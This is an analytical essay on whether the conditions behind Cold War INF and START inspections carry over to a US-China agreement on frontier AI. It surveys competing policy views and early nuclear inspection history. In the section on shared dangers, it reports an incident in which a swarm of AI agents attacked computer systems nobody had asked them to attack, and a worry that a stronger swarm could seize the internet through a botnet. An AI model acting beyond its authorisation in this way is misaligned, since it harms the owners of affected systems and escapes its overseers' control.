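# Whether the Parity Behind Cold War Arms Inspection Exists Between the United States and China in Frontier AI

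## What parity, equal inspection rights and mutual vulnerability meant in INF and START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 were agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that eliminated or limited nuclear missiles. Both treaties let each country send inspectors to the other's weapons sites, including missile bases under INF. Their 1972 treaty on missile defences had left all checking to satellites and other remote sensors.

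The INF and START treaties now serve as a comparison for a possible agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Any such agreement would need a way to check compliance, and one candidate is on-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit another party's facility. The usual doubt is that American and Soviet inspectors worked under conditions that may be missing in AI. The two sides had roughly equal forces, they inspected each other under equal rules, and each could destroy the other whatever the other did. These three conditions need separate definitions before anyone can judge whether they produced the treaties, because they appeared together in the 1980s and are easy to treat as one.

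### What INF abolished and how inspectors checked it

INF required each side to destroy all its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers and support equipment, within three years of the treaty entering into force on 1 June 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) puts the total at 2,692 missiles. The usual breakdown is 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The lists that the two governments exchanged at signing, which describe their stocks on 1 November 1987, give 1,752 Soviet and 859 American missiles. On either count, the Soviet Union gave up about two missiles for every American one. The gap in warheads was wider because each SS-20, the mobile Soviet missile that had prompted NATO's own deployments, carried three.

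Verification began with a declaration, a list of sites and equipment that each party handed over for inspectors to check. The INF declarations listed individual bases with their map coordinates. The American entry for Greenham Common in England shows 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers, and the Soviet entry for Postavy shows nine SS-20s and nine launchers. Each side sent the other an update every six months. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit nearly all the listed sites to compare the first update with what was there.

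After that, each side could make short-notice visits under a yearly quota of 20 in the first three years, 15 in the next five and ten in the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice and named the airport, but its team leader did not name the site until between four and 24 hours after landing. Once the site was named, the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers out of it within one hour and get the team there within nine. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed, to patrol the perimeter, search vehicles at the exits and look inside any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile.

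The same rules restricted what inspectors could learn. They could view and measure a declared missile only from the outside. They could not use cameras, but the host took photographs at their request. Such rules respond to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses or secrets. The quota also covered only sites that a party had declared, including former ones, so INF gave neither side the right to inspect an arbitrary warehouse. Elsewhere, each side relied on its national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote ways of monitoring a rival, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

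INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to International Information Programs, a U.S. government information service. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States cited Russian noncompliance and gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, 2019, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*).

### START's equal ceilings

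START reduced the long-range weapons that the two countries aimed at each other's homelands, but did not abolish any class of them. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each side had seven years to come down to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles, counting intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together. Ballistic missiles could carry no more than 4,900 of those warheads, including no more than 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles.

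The 6,000 limit applied to warheads as counted under agreed rules, and that count could differ a good deal from the number in the arsenal. Each type of missile counted for a fixed number of warheads. A bomber armed with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted for ten if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, up to 150 such aircraft on the American side and 180 on the Soviet. A nuclear bomber without those missiles counted for one, however many bombs it could carry. These rules let the negotiators put two differently built forces under one ceiling, though some burdens still fell on one side. *START* (1991), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty, describes reductions to "equal aggregate levels" and then lists a Soviet promise, in a side letter, to eliminate 22 launchers of the heavy SS-18 missile every year for seven years.

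Inspection under START was more elaborate than under INF because inspectors had to confirm the number of weapons, not mostly their absence. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* gave each side 15 visits a year to check declared data and ten to check that a chosen missile carried no more warheads than the number counted for it, with at most two of each kind at any one facility. A side that suspected covert assembly of mobile missiles at certain listed plants could demand a visit, but each one counted against its 15. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts the yearly allowance of short-notice visits at 28, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 70 sites subject to inspection in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Inspectors could therefore see at most 40 per cent of the sites in a year, but a side that cheated still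 had to worry about detection because it could not know which sites they would visit.

START also made it easier for each party to monitor the other remotely. Up to seven times a year, a party could require the other to move the mobile missile launchers or bombers at a chosen base into the open within 12 hours. Each party also had to broadcast the technical data from its missile flight tests and could encrypt the data from at most 11 tests a year.

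### Parity and equal rights

Parity is rough equality in the forces or capabilities that matter to a contest, even where their makeup differs. It describes the arsenals, not the terms of a treaty. The U.S. State Department dates rough strategic parity between the United States and the Soviet Union to the mid-1970s. Parity did not mean that the forces matched item for item, as the START bomber rules show.

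Whether parity exists also depends on what one counts. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in the overall strategic contest, but the Soviet Union had twice as many of the missiles that INF abolished. The treaty still set the same limit of zero for both sides, so the Soviet Union had to make larger cuts. Negotiators can therefore set equal limits even when the two sides start with unequal stocks.

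The text of both treaties gave the two sides equal inspection rights. In preparing for the INF talks, the United States and its NATO allies had decided to require "equality both in limits and rights," and the inspection articles of both treaties grant rights to each party with the phrase "shall have the right." Inspection was therefore reciprocal, meaning that each side could examine the other's sites under the same rules, but the two sides did not need to have the same things to inspect. Under INF, American inspectors could watch the gates of the Votkinsk plant in Russia around the clock because it assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20. The United States had no such plant, so to keep the rights equal, the treaty let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a factory at Magna, Utah, that had once made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile.

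Some American officials at first sought unequal terms. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) recounts how the Pentagon, convinced that American technology was ahead, pressed in 1971 for a treaty on missile defences that would allow the United States four bases to the Soviet Union's one. American negotiators then reduced the demand to two for one. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger eventually concluded that Moscow would accept only equal terms, and the 1972 treaty allowed each side two bases.

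### Mutual vulnerability and the second strike

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. In nuclear strategy it rests on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still reach the attacker. The classic statement is the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* by Robert McNamara (1967), then the American defence secretary. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He added that this ability had to be credible as well as real, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces by attacking first.

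McNamara's figures show why the two sides' arsenals did not need to be equal in size. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, most of them hard to destroy in a surprise attack because they were in buried silos, on submarines at sea or on bombers ready to fly. He estimated that 400 of them reaching the Soviet Union would kill over a third of its population and destroy half its industry. To prevent this, a Soviet attack and Soviet defences would together have had to stop more than 1,800 of the weapons.

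The reasoning fits into one line. Let *N* be the number of weapons a state has, *s* the share that would survive a first strike, *p* the share of survivors that would get through the enemy's defences, and *D* the number that must arrive to do unacceptable harm. The state holds a second-strike capability when

*N* × *s* × *p* ≥ *D*.

The size of the enemy's arsenal matters only indirectly, if more enemy missiles mean a lower *s*. If *D* is 400, a country with 1,000 weapons on submarines, of which 80 per cent survive and 60 per cent of those get through, can deliver 480. That is enough, even against a rival with ten times as many weapons. A country with 5,000 weapons at exposed airfields, of which 5 per cent survive, is left with 250, which is too few even if all of them get through. A state can therefore hold its rival at risk while outnumbered, and parity alone does not protect a state from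 a disarming strike.

Soviet planners in the 1960s appear to have tried to increase the share of their forces that would survive an American first strike and could retaliate. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara read the deployment of small SS-11 missiles in hardened and dispersed silos as evidence of this aim. He told the president that American planning should take it into account.

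Missile defences reduce the other term, *p*. If one side could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles fired back, the other side would lose its deterrent and might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Within five years the two governments had agreed on it, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, barred both from defending their national territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two local sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The parties also gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. One hundred interceptors could not lower *p* far against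 a retaliatory force of many hundreds of missiles. Each country left "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles, according to FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

The ABM Treaty is evidence that the conditions do not always occur together. It set equal limits and protected mutual vulnerability, but it came before the date the State Department gives for strategic parity and involved no on-site inspection.

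### What there is to compare in AI

Comparisons between the United States and China in frontier AI use several measures, and the two countries' standing varies from one to the next. A model is trained software, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output. Analysts test models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks and use the scores to estimate the capability gap, which is how far one country's best models trail the other's, usually in months. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the output of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that can hold many thousands of them with power and cooling equipment. Chip supply covers everything that determines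 how much compute a country can add next year, including chip design, fabrication plants, the machines inside those plants and access to foreign producers.

An inspector could count chips, and a large data centre is about as easy to find from orbit as a missile base. Capability is harder to measure because it is not a stock of objects. The Soviet Union had one fewer SS-20 each time it cut one up, but a company that deletes a model loses nothing if a copy exists elsewhere, and a copy fits on a few storage drives. Researchers who find a better training method can get a stronger model out of the same chips, so capability can grow while every item on a declaration stays the same. An operator can also get better results from an existing model by giving it more compute to work through a problem. Companies keep some models unreleased, so outsiders cannot test them. A hall of chips that trains a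 frontier model this month may spend the next answering customers' questions, and the two uses look much alike from the outside. START's negotiators could agree to count a certain bomber as ten warheads because both sides knew roughly what a bomber could do and expected that to hold for years.

### What would count as a counterpart

Parity here means that the difference between the two countries is small enough, or sufficiently offset by strengths elsewhere, that neither government expects it to settle the contest. The gap in months is not enough to establish this, because six months may matter little if the follower reliably catches up, but a great deal if the leader can use that time to secure a decisive lead, one so large and lasting that the rival can no longer catch up or resist. Parity therefore exists if the follower's lag is clearly shorter than the time the leader would need to make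 its lead permanent, and looks likely to stay shorter for the life of an agreement. Evidence on compute and chip supply bears on whether it would stay shorter.

Equal inspection rights would have a counterpart in frontier AI if the United States and China could write one set of rules, with the same thresholds for both, and each would get real assurance from using them. A rule might, for example, cover every data centre above a certain number of H100-equivalents. There would be no counterpart if the same rules exposed most of one country's frontier work and little of the other's, or if one side gave away far more in secrets than it gained in knowledge. Negotiators can create some symmetry, as they did with Soviet inspection at the Magna factory gate, though the inspectors presumably learned little there about current American missile production.

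Mutual vulnerability would carry over if each country could still do the other unacceptable harm, by AI or other means, no matter how far it fell behind in AI, and if both governments believed this. China's nuclear forces might be able to do such harm, but that depends on whether advanced AI could sufficiently reduce *s*, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or *p*, by making missile defence work. A lagging state might also be able to sabotage the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive. If a large American or Chinese lead would remove both threats, mutual vulnerability is absent, however close the two countries' models are today.

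## Four views on whether the Cold War conditions carry over to AI

People who write about AI and arms control draw four broad conclusions about the American-Soviet precedent. Some see no counterpart in AI to the conditions behind INF and START. Others see a rough one, because the two countries have models of similar strength and each can wreck the other's projects. A third group thinks parity matters less than shared danger and good methods of checking. The rest want the United States to protect its lead now and bargain from it later. Few of these writers set out to discuss parity. Most express their views on inspection while arguing about whether to slow AI down or how to compete with China.

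### No counterpart, because a lead may last

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a careful version of the argument that AI lacks a basis for the Cold War bargain. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, tests the argument on an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the process that produces a model) that used more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. A jointly governed secretariat would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep building stronger models, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing, which would reduce the risk of strategic surprise.

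Daley then considers when a government would want such an arrangement. The reasoning that leads to a refusal has four steps:

1. Monitoring tells each government early what the other is about to build.
2. A government with early warning can respond, for instance by rushing more resources into its own AI work.
3. If a large enough lead in frontier AI gives its holder lasting and decisive power, a quick response by the rival is one of the few things that can still stop the leader.
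4. The leader therefore loses by giving warning and has no incentive to accept monitoring, even though the state that expects to trail may welcome it.

Daley leaves the third step open. He also says both governments would want monitoring if they expected development to continue, if neither thought a small temporary lead would become a long monopoly, and if an emergency scramble to catch up would harm them more than secrecy would help them. His argument therefore depends more on whether a lead can last than on how many months long it is today.

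He calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from the old treaties about access, leaks and how much doubt to tolerate. But some of those treaties rested partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race that might end in a durable monopoly may offer "no comparable basis for restraint".

Unlike most nuclear leads, a lead in AI might tend to grow, because AI now helps to build AI. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of it. A company whose AI does more of the research could pull further ahead with each generation of models.

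However, followers can copy the leader, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models. If copying is fast enough, the leader loses its research advantage before it becomes permanent, and Daley's third step fails.

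Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, oppose AI arms control on other grounds. They argue that China is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which companies build products, and in the hardware to run advanced AI. A limit would hold back the United States and give China time to catch up. It would also bind only the United States in practice, because the rule of law enforces treaties there, while the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that its members ignore them. They conclude that China favours arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that the United States should refuse. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet record of compliance. On this account, reciprocal inspection would apply equally to both countries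 in its terms but not in practice.

Being behind in AI would give Beijing a reason to propose limits whether or not it planned to obey them, so its proposals cannot show whether it intends to comply. Dodge and Hochberg cite the global action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization that Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. A government that feared the technology, or a rival's monopoly on it, might have proposed the same things. China's attitude to inspection would be better evidence of its intentions. A government that meant to cheat should want weak checks. Strong checks would be less of a threat to a government that meant to comply, though even an honest one might keep inspectors out to protect its secrets.

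Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. That figure comes from a section of their paper that, they say, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. In the same section, they argue that inspectors could not check an AI agreement because the same model can draft legal documents and then phishing emails with no visible change in the equipment. But their policy also requires governments to know where advanced chips are and who is using them, which is much the same information inspectors would want.

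Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker with stakes in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, also expects no inspections, though he estimates the gap differently. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) judges that China's AI industry is approaching parity with the American one. He still doubts that either government will accept limits on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies are pursuing it too. Software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, and inspections would give each country new ways to spy on systems the other is working hard to protect. If Ferguson is right, parity is not enough to produce inspection, so news that Chinese models are catching up does little to strengthen the case for a treaty.

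### A rough counterpart in similar strength and mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, directly compares AI with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

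Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that one country's attempt to build superintelligence could threaten rival states' survival in two ways. The country might succeed and become impossible to resist, or it might lose control of what it had built. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the attempt, and they would have the means, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The three concluded that no country could bid for dominance without expecting sabotage. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

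The resemblance to mutual vulnerability is limited by timing. A missile submarine can retaliate after an attack on its country, but a saboteur has to act before the leading state's advantage is complete. The standoff therefore holds only if the trailing state notices its rival's progress in time and can still reach its target.

Rough equality in the two countries' models would help, since a small lead leaves the front-runner little time to finish before its rival reacts. China also looks stronger when its strengths beyond AI models are counted. Ferguson argues that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will come to depend on drone manufacturing, AI capability and infrastructure, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. The United States has the leading AI sector and far more recent experience of war, while China dominates drone manufacturing. Ferguson cites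 an expected Chinese output of 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, against a Pentagon plan for 300,000 by 2027. The Chinese figure presumably includes civilian drones, so the comparison overstates the military gap, but factories that make civilian drones can also make military ones.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects to the idea of a single lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) imagines that the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that the important difference in capability is one that changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American defences could neither detect nor recover from. A country could top every benchmark without having such a system.

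Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he worries about how Beijing would view a very large American lead. He cites FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned in a March 2025 report that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort while they still could. On this reading, the lead itself creates a danger of attack that increases as the lead grows.

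That possibility weakens Daley's case for refusal. The leading state in his argument rejects monitoring because it expects to win if the rival learns nothing in time. A leading state that expects sabotage may prefer to let the rival confirm that the leader's data centres are doing ordinary work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favoured more transparency about data centres to make the standoff more stable. But deterrence does not necessarily lead to inspections. A state that wants the option of sabotage needs intelligence about its target, and it may be content to get it from spies and satellites. The ABM Treaty protected mutual vulnerability without on-site inspection.

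An AI accident in one country could also harm the other. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, causing little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chinese computers would be as vulnerable as American ones.

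The United States and China are both exposed to AI accidents, so each government has an interest in how safely the other's laboratories work, whichever is ahead. This shared exposure does not deter a bid for dominance the way a retaliatory missile force deters an attack, because nobody chooses when an accident happens and so neither government can use one as a threat.

### Shared dangers in place of parity

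People who think an agreement can work without parity start from that interest. They argue that some outcomes would be terrible for both countries no matter which one caused them. Governments that see this have a reason to hold back, but they don't because they are unsure the other side will keep its word. Verification can reduce that doubt. Two unequal countries can therefore make and verify an agreement, provided they fear the same outcomes.

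Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far-reaching agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans some dangerous research, while letting people keep access to current AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned for many years that superintelligence could end humanity. Verification is a key part of the design because the parties do not trust one another. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American technological lead and might leak sensitive information, but they accept this because they think racing is worse.

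Their estimate of the danger explains why their argument doesn't need parity. If both governments believed that whoever built superintelligence would lose control of it, neither would see any value in a lead. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and otherwise expected to dominate the century, might well keep developing it. The less certain the shared danger looks, the more it matters who is ahead.

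A more modest case comes from *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Safe AI Forum, which arranges exchanges between Chinese and Western AI experts. Its twelve authors include researchers based in China, the United States and Britain. They argue that verification can give countries more confidence that others are upholding shared safety commitments, and that this could widen the scope for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that cross borders. They draw on earlier cases of cooperation and examine how to turn broad governance goals into specific, checkable claims.

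In their summary of the paper, Shih and colleagues take no position on parity or on which country leads. They are better read as supplying tools for an agreement between unequal parties than as arguing that equality does not matter. They also caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The joint authorship is some evidence that people on both sides can discuss verification in common terms, though none of the twelve authors can commit a government.

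Other writers apply similar reasoning to slowing AI down. Before the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued that efforts to control AI are shorter of time than of chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could help create that time together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* adds that verification technology would let both countries pace automated AI development without naive trust, and cites nuclear agreements as the precedent. That precedent is weakened by the possibility that American and Soviet negotiators needed parity to reach those agreements.

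Inequality can even be a reason to cooperate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, technical research on frontier AI safety is well established in the United States and relatively new in China. The think tank proposes that the two countries share limited information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect dangerous capabilities. China would gain expertise, and the United States would face less risk of an accident caused by Chinese models. This exchange would not require inspectors, so its success would reveal little about whether either government would let the other inspect its data centres.

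The approach depends on whether the two governments fear the same outcomes. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds encouraging signs that they are starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. Among these signs are recent public remarks by heads of AI laboratories, including Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. However, company leaders do not make treaties, and some official statements have played down safety. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

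Daley doubts that good checks can do as much as their supporters hope, because verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Even a shared interest may not be enough, as the 1963 test-ban talks illustrate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than the findings of technical experts. The negotiators also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty agreed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

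Agreement is easier on narrow dangers. Ferguson, who expects no deal on the frontier itself, thinks the two powers may still cooperate to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar concession, telling CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Neither agreement would require the leading country to give up its lead. Both could therefore succeed between unequal powers, and it would still be uncertain whether such powers would accept inspectors at the sites where the lead is made.

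### Keeping the lead and bargaining from it

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the strategy of leading first and bargaining later. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence to follow quickly, once AI could do the work of AI researchers. He believed that a lead of even a few months might then decide a war. An arms-control agreement between near equals therefore seemed unstable to him, because either side could break out of it and gain such a lead.

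Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to secure its laboratories against theft, build more computing capacity and hold a clear lead. Once its victory was clear to everyone, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for restraint. He expected China to accept because it would have no better option. The United States would have reason to make the offer because China, if cornered, might try to sabotage its work. Contrary to the usual reading of the Cold War, he saw parity as the dangerous condition, since a sprint brings the most advantage when the two sides are close.

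He wrote before January 2025, when the release of DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many investors that Chinese laboratories could compete at low cost. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day. Since then, it has been harder to take for granted the clear and visible American lead that his plan starts from.

Amodei keeps the first half of this strategy in his essays of September and November 2026. In September he proposed slowing how fast companies improve their models. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and those in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He says the order of these steps is somewhat flexible and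 expects some to be much harder than others.

In a passage Shultz quotes, Amodei writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, and if they did not, they could dominate democracies militarily.

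He also wants to lengthen the American lead through measures that include refusing to sell China AI chips or chipmaking equipment, acting against unauthorised distillation, and tightening security at American AI companies. He believes that these measures, if carried out well, would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period in which he expects AI to matter most to geopolitics. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes this prediction in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article reprinted from China's state-run *Global Times*.

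Amodei (2026) restates the plan in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which now names China directly and wants the United States to pursue coordination with it on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rules out a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who fear that caution would let China win the race by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks for three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

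In these essays, the lead provides time to work on safety and protection against a hostile state. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during talks with China rather than offer to lift them as a concession. He clearly favors keeping the lead, so he is a doubtful example of someone who would trade it. Anthropic takes a similar position in a paper that presents two scenarios for 2028. It calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial and says their task is largely to avoid squandering it.

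The September essay discusses verification in most detail for American companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors, and by November had begun working with them. Embedding evaluators is a form of on-site inspection, and experience with it might help the designers of an international scheme. But reports from an American evaluator about an American company would reassure Beijing only if Beijing had reason to believe them.

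Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose that the United States give up its advantage in return for Chinese restraint. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. The think tank IFP recommends preserving American leadership, for example by making sure that companies can build data centres at home. It also wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint risk guidelines and prepare verification measures.

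Goldstein and Salib's view is compatible with that of Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to seek limits because it is behind, although the two appear to conflict. A trailing country gains from a rule that slows the leader and lets others catch up, but loses from one that holds every country at its current level. Being behind could therefore lead China to push for the first kind of rule and refuse the second.

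Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms and technology analyst quoted by Sputnik, finds it contradictory for Amodei to say that pacing will need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Both were speaking to a state newspaper. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in holding competitors back, but that does not make the strategic argument wrong. Xiang's objection is harder to dismiss, because a government that hears its rival plan to widen the gap has reason to treat an offer of talks as the rival's attempt to gain time.

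Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. His group has modelled the effect of shorter delays. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors. If such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the median projection is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are highly uncertain. A six-month lead would cover delays of that length, but a slowdown of many years would need China to slow down as well.

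Lifland would also reverse the order of events. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. China might use the pause to catch up, but Lifland accepts that risk because he thinks a domestic slowdown, which could last only as long as the American lead, would leave too much danger.

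Daley's reasoning brings out another difficulty with trading a lead. A larger lead is worth more as a bargaining chip, but it also leaves the leader with less need of a deal. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a country close to a monopoly would stop to share it. Aschenbrenner's answer was that the United States would want to avoid a desperate attack. If so, his plan needs the United States to have some of the vulnerability that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because it would have little reason to keep its side of the bargain if no rival could hurt it.

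### The question each view depends on

These disagreements come down to a few facts about the technology and about the two governments.

| View | Factual question | Answer that would support the view |
|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | Can a lead in frontier AI become permanent before the follower catches up? | Yes, and the leader expects it to |
| Rough counterpart | Could a country that fell behind still stop or badly hurt the leader? | Yes, in time, and both governments know it |
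| Shared dangers in place of parity | Do both governments fear the same outcomes enough to accept checks, whoever is ahead? | Yes, including checks at frontier sites |
| Lead first, then bargain | Would China accept verified limits while it was clearly behind? | Yes, and the United States can hold its lead until then |

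## Did INF and START depend on parity?

Parity alone was not enough to open Soviet missile bases to inspectors. The State Department dates rough strategic parity to the mid-1970s, more than a decade before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It is harder to tell whether inspection needed parity, because most earlier offers of inspection came while the United States was well ahead, and they usually failed for several reasons at once.

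### Offers and refusals while the United States led

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for international control to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, and license and inspect the rest. No government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before settling how to check compliance. Moscow also objected to losing its veto and to an authority in which it expected America's friends to hold the majority.

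The imbalance mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile and knew how to make more. But the plan was also in doubt in Washington. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes the 1946 debate between the Acheson-Lilienthal Committee, whose report Baruch had adapted, and a much larger group of officials and experts. The committee argued that only an international agency could manage a technology with both civilian and military uses. The larger group wanted to keep American nuclear superiority for as long as possible. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States would have carried out its own offer.

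American intelligence officers soon noticed that inspection could hurt the leader too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite a 1951 estimate in which the CIA warned that thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which Soviet intelligence knew little. It expected the United States to gain more general information than the Soviet Union would, because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA recommended restricting what inspectors could see, even though it thought only unrestricted inspection would ensure full Soviet disclosure.

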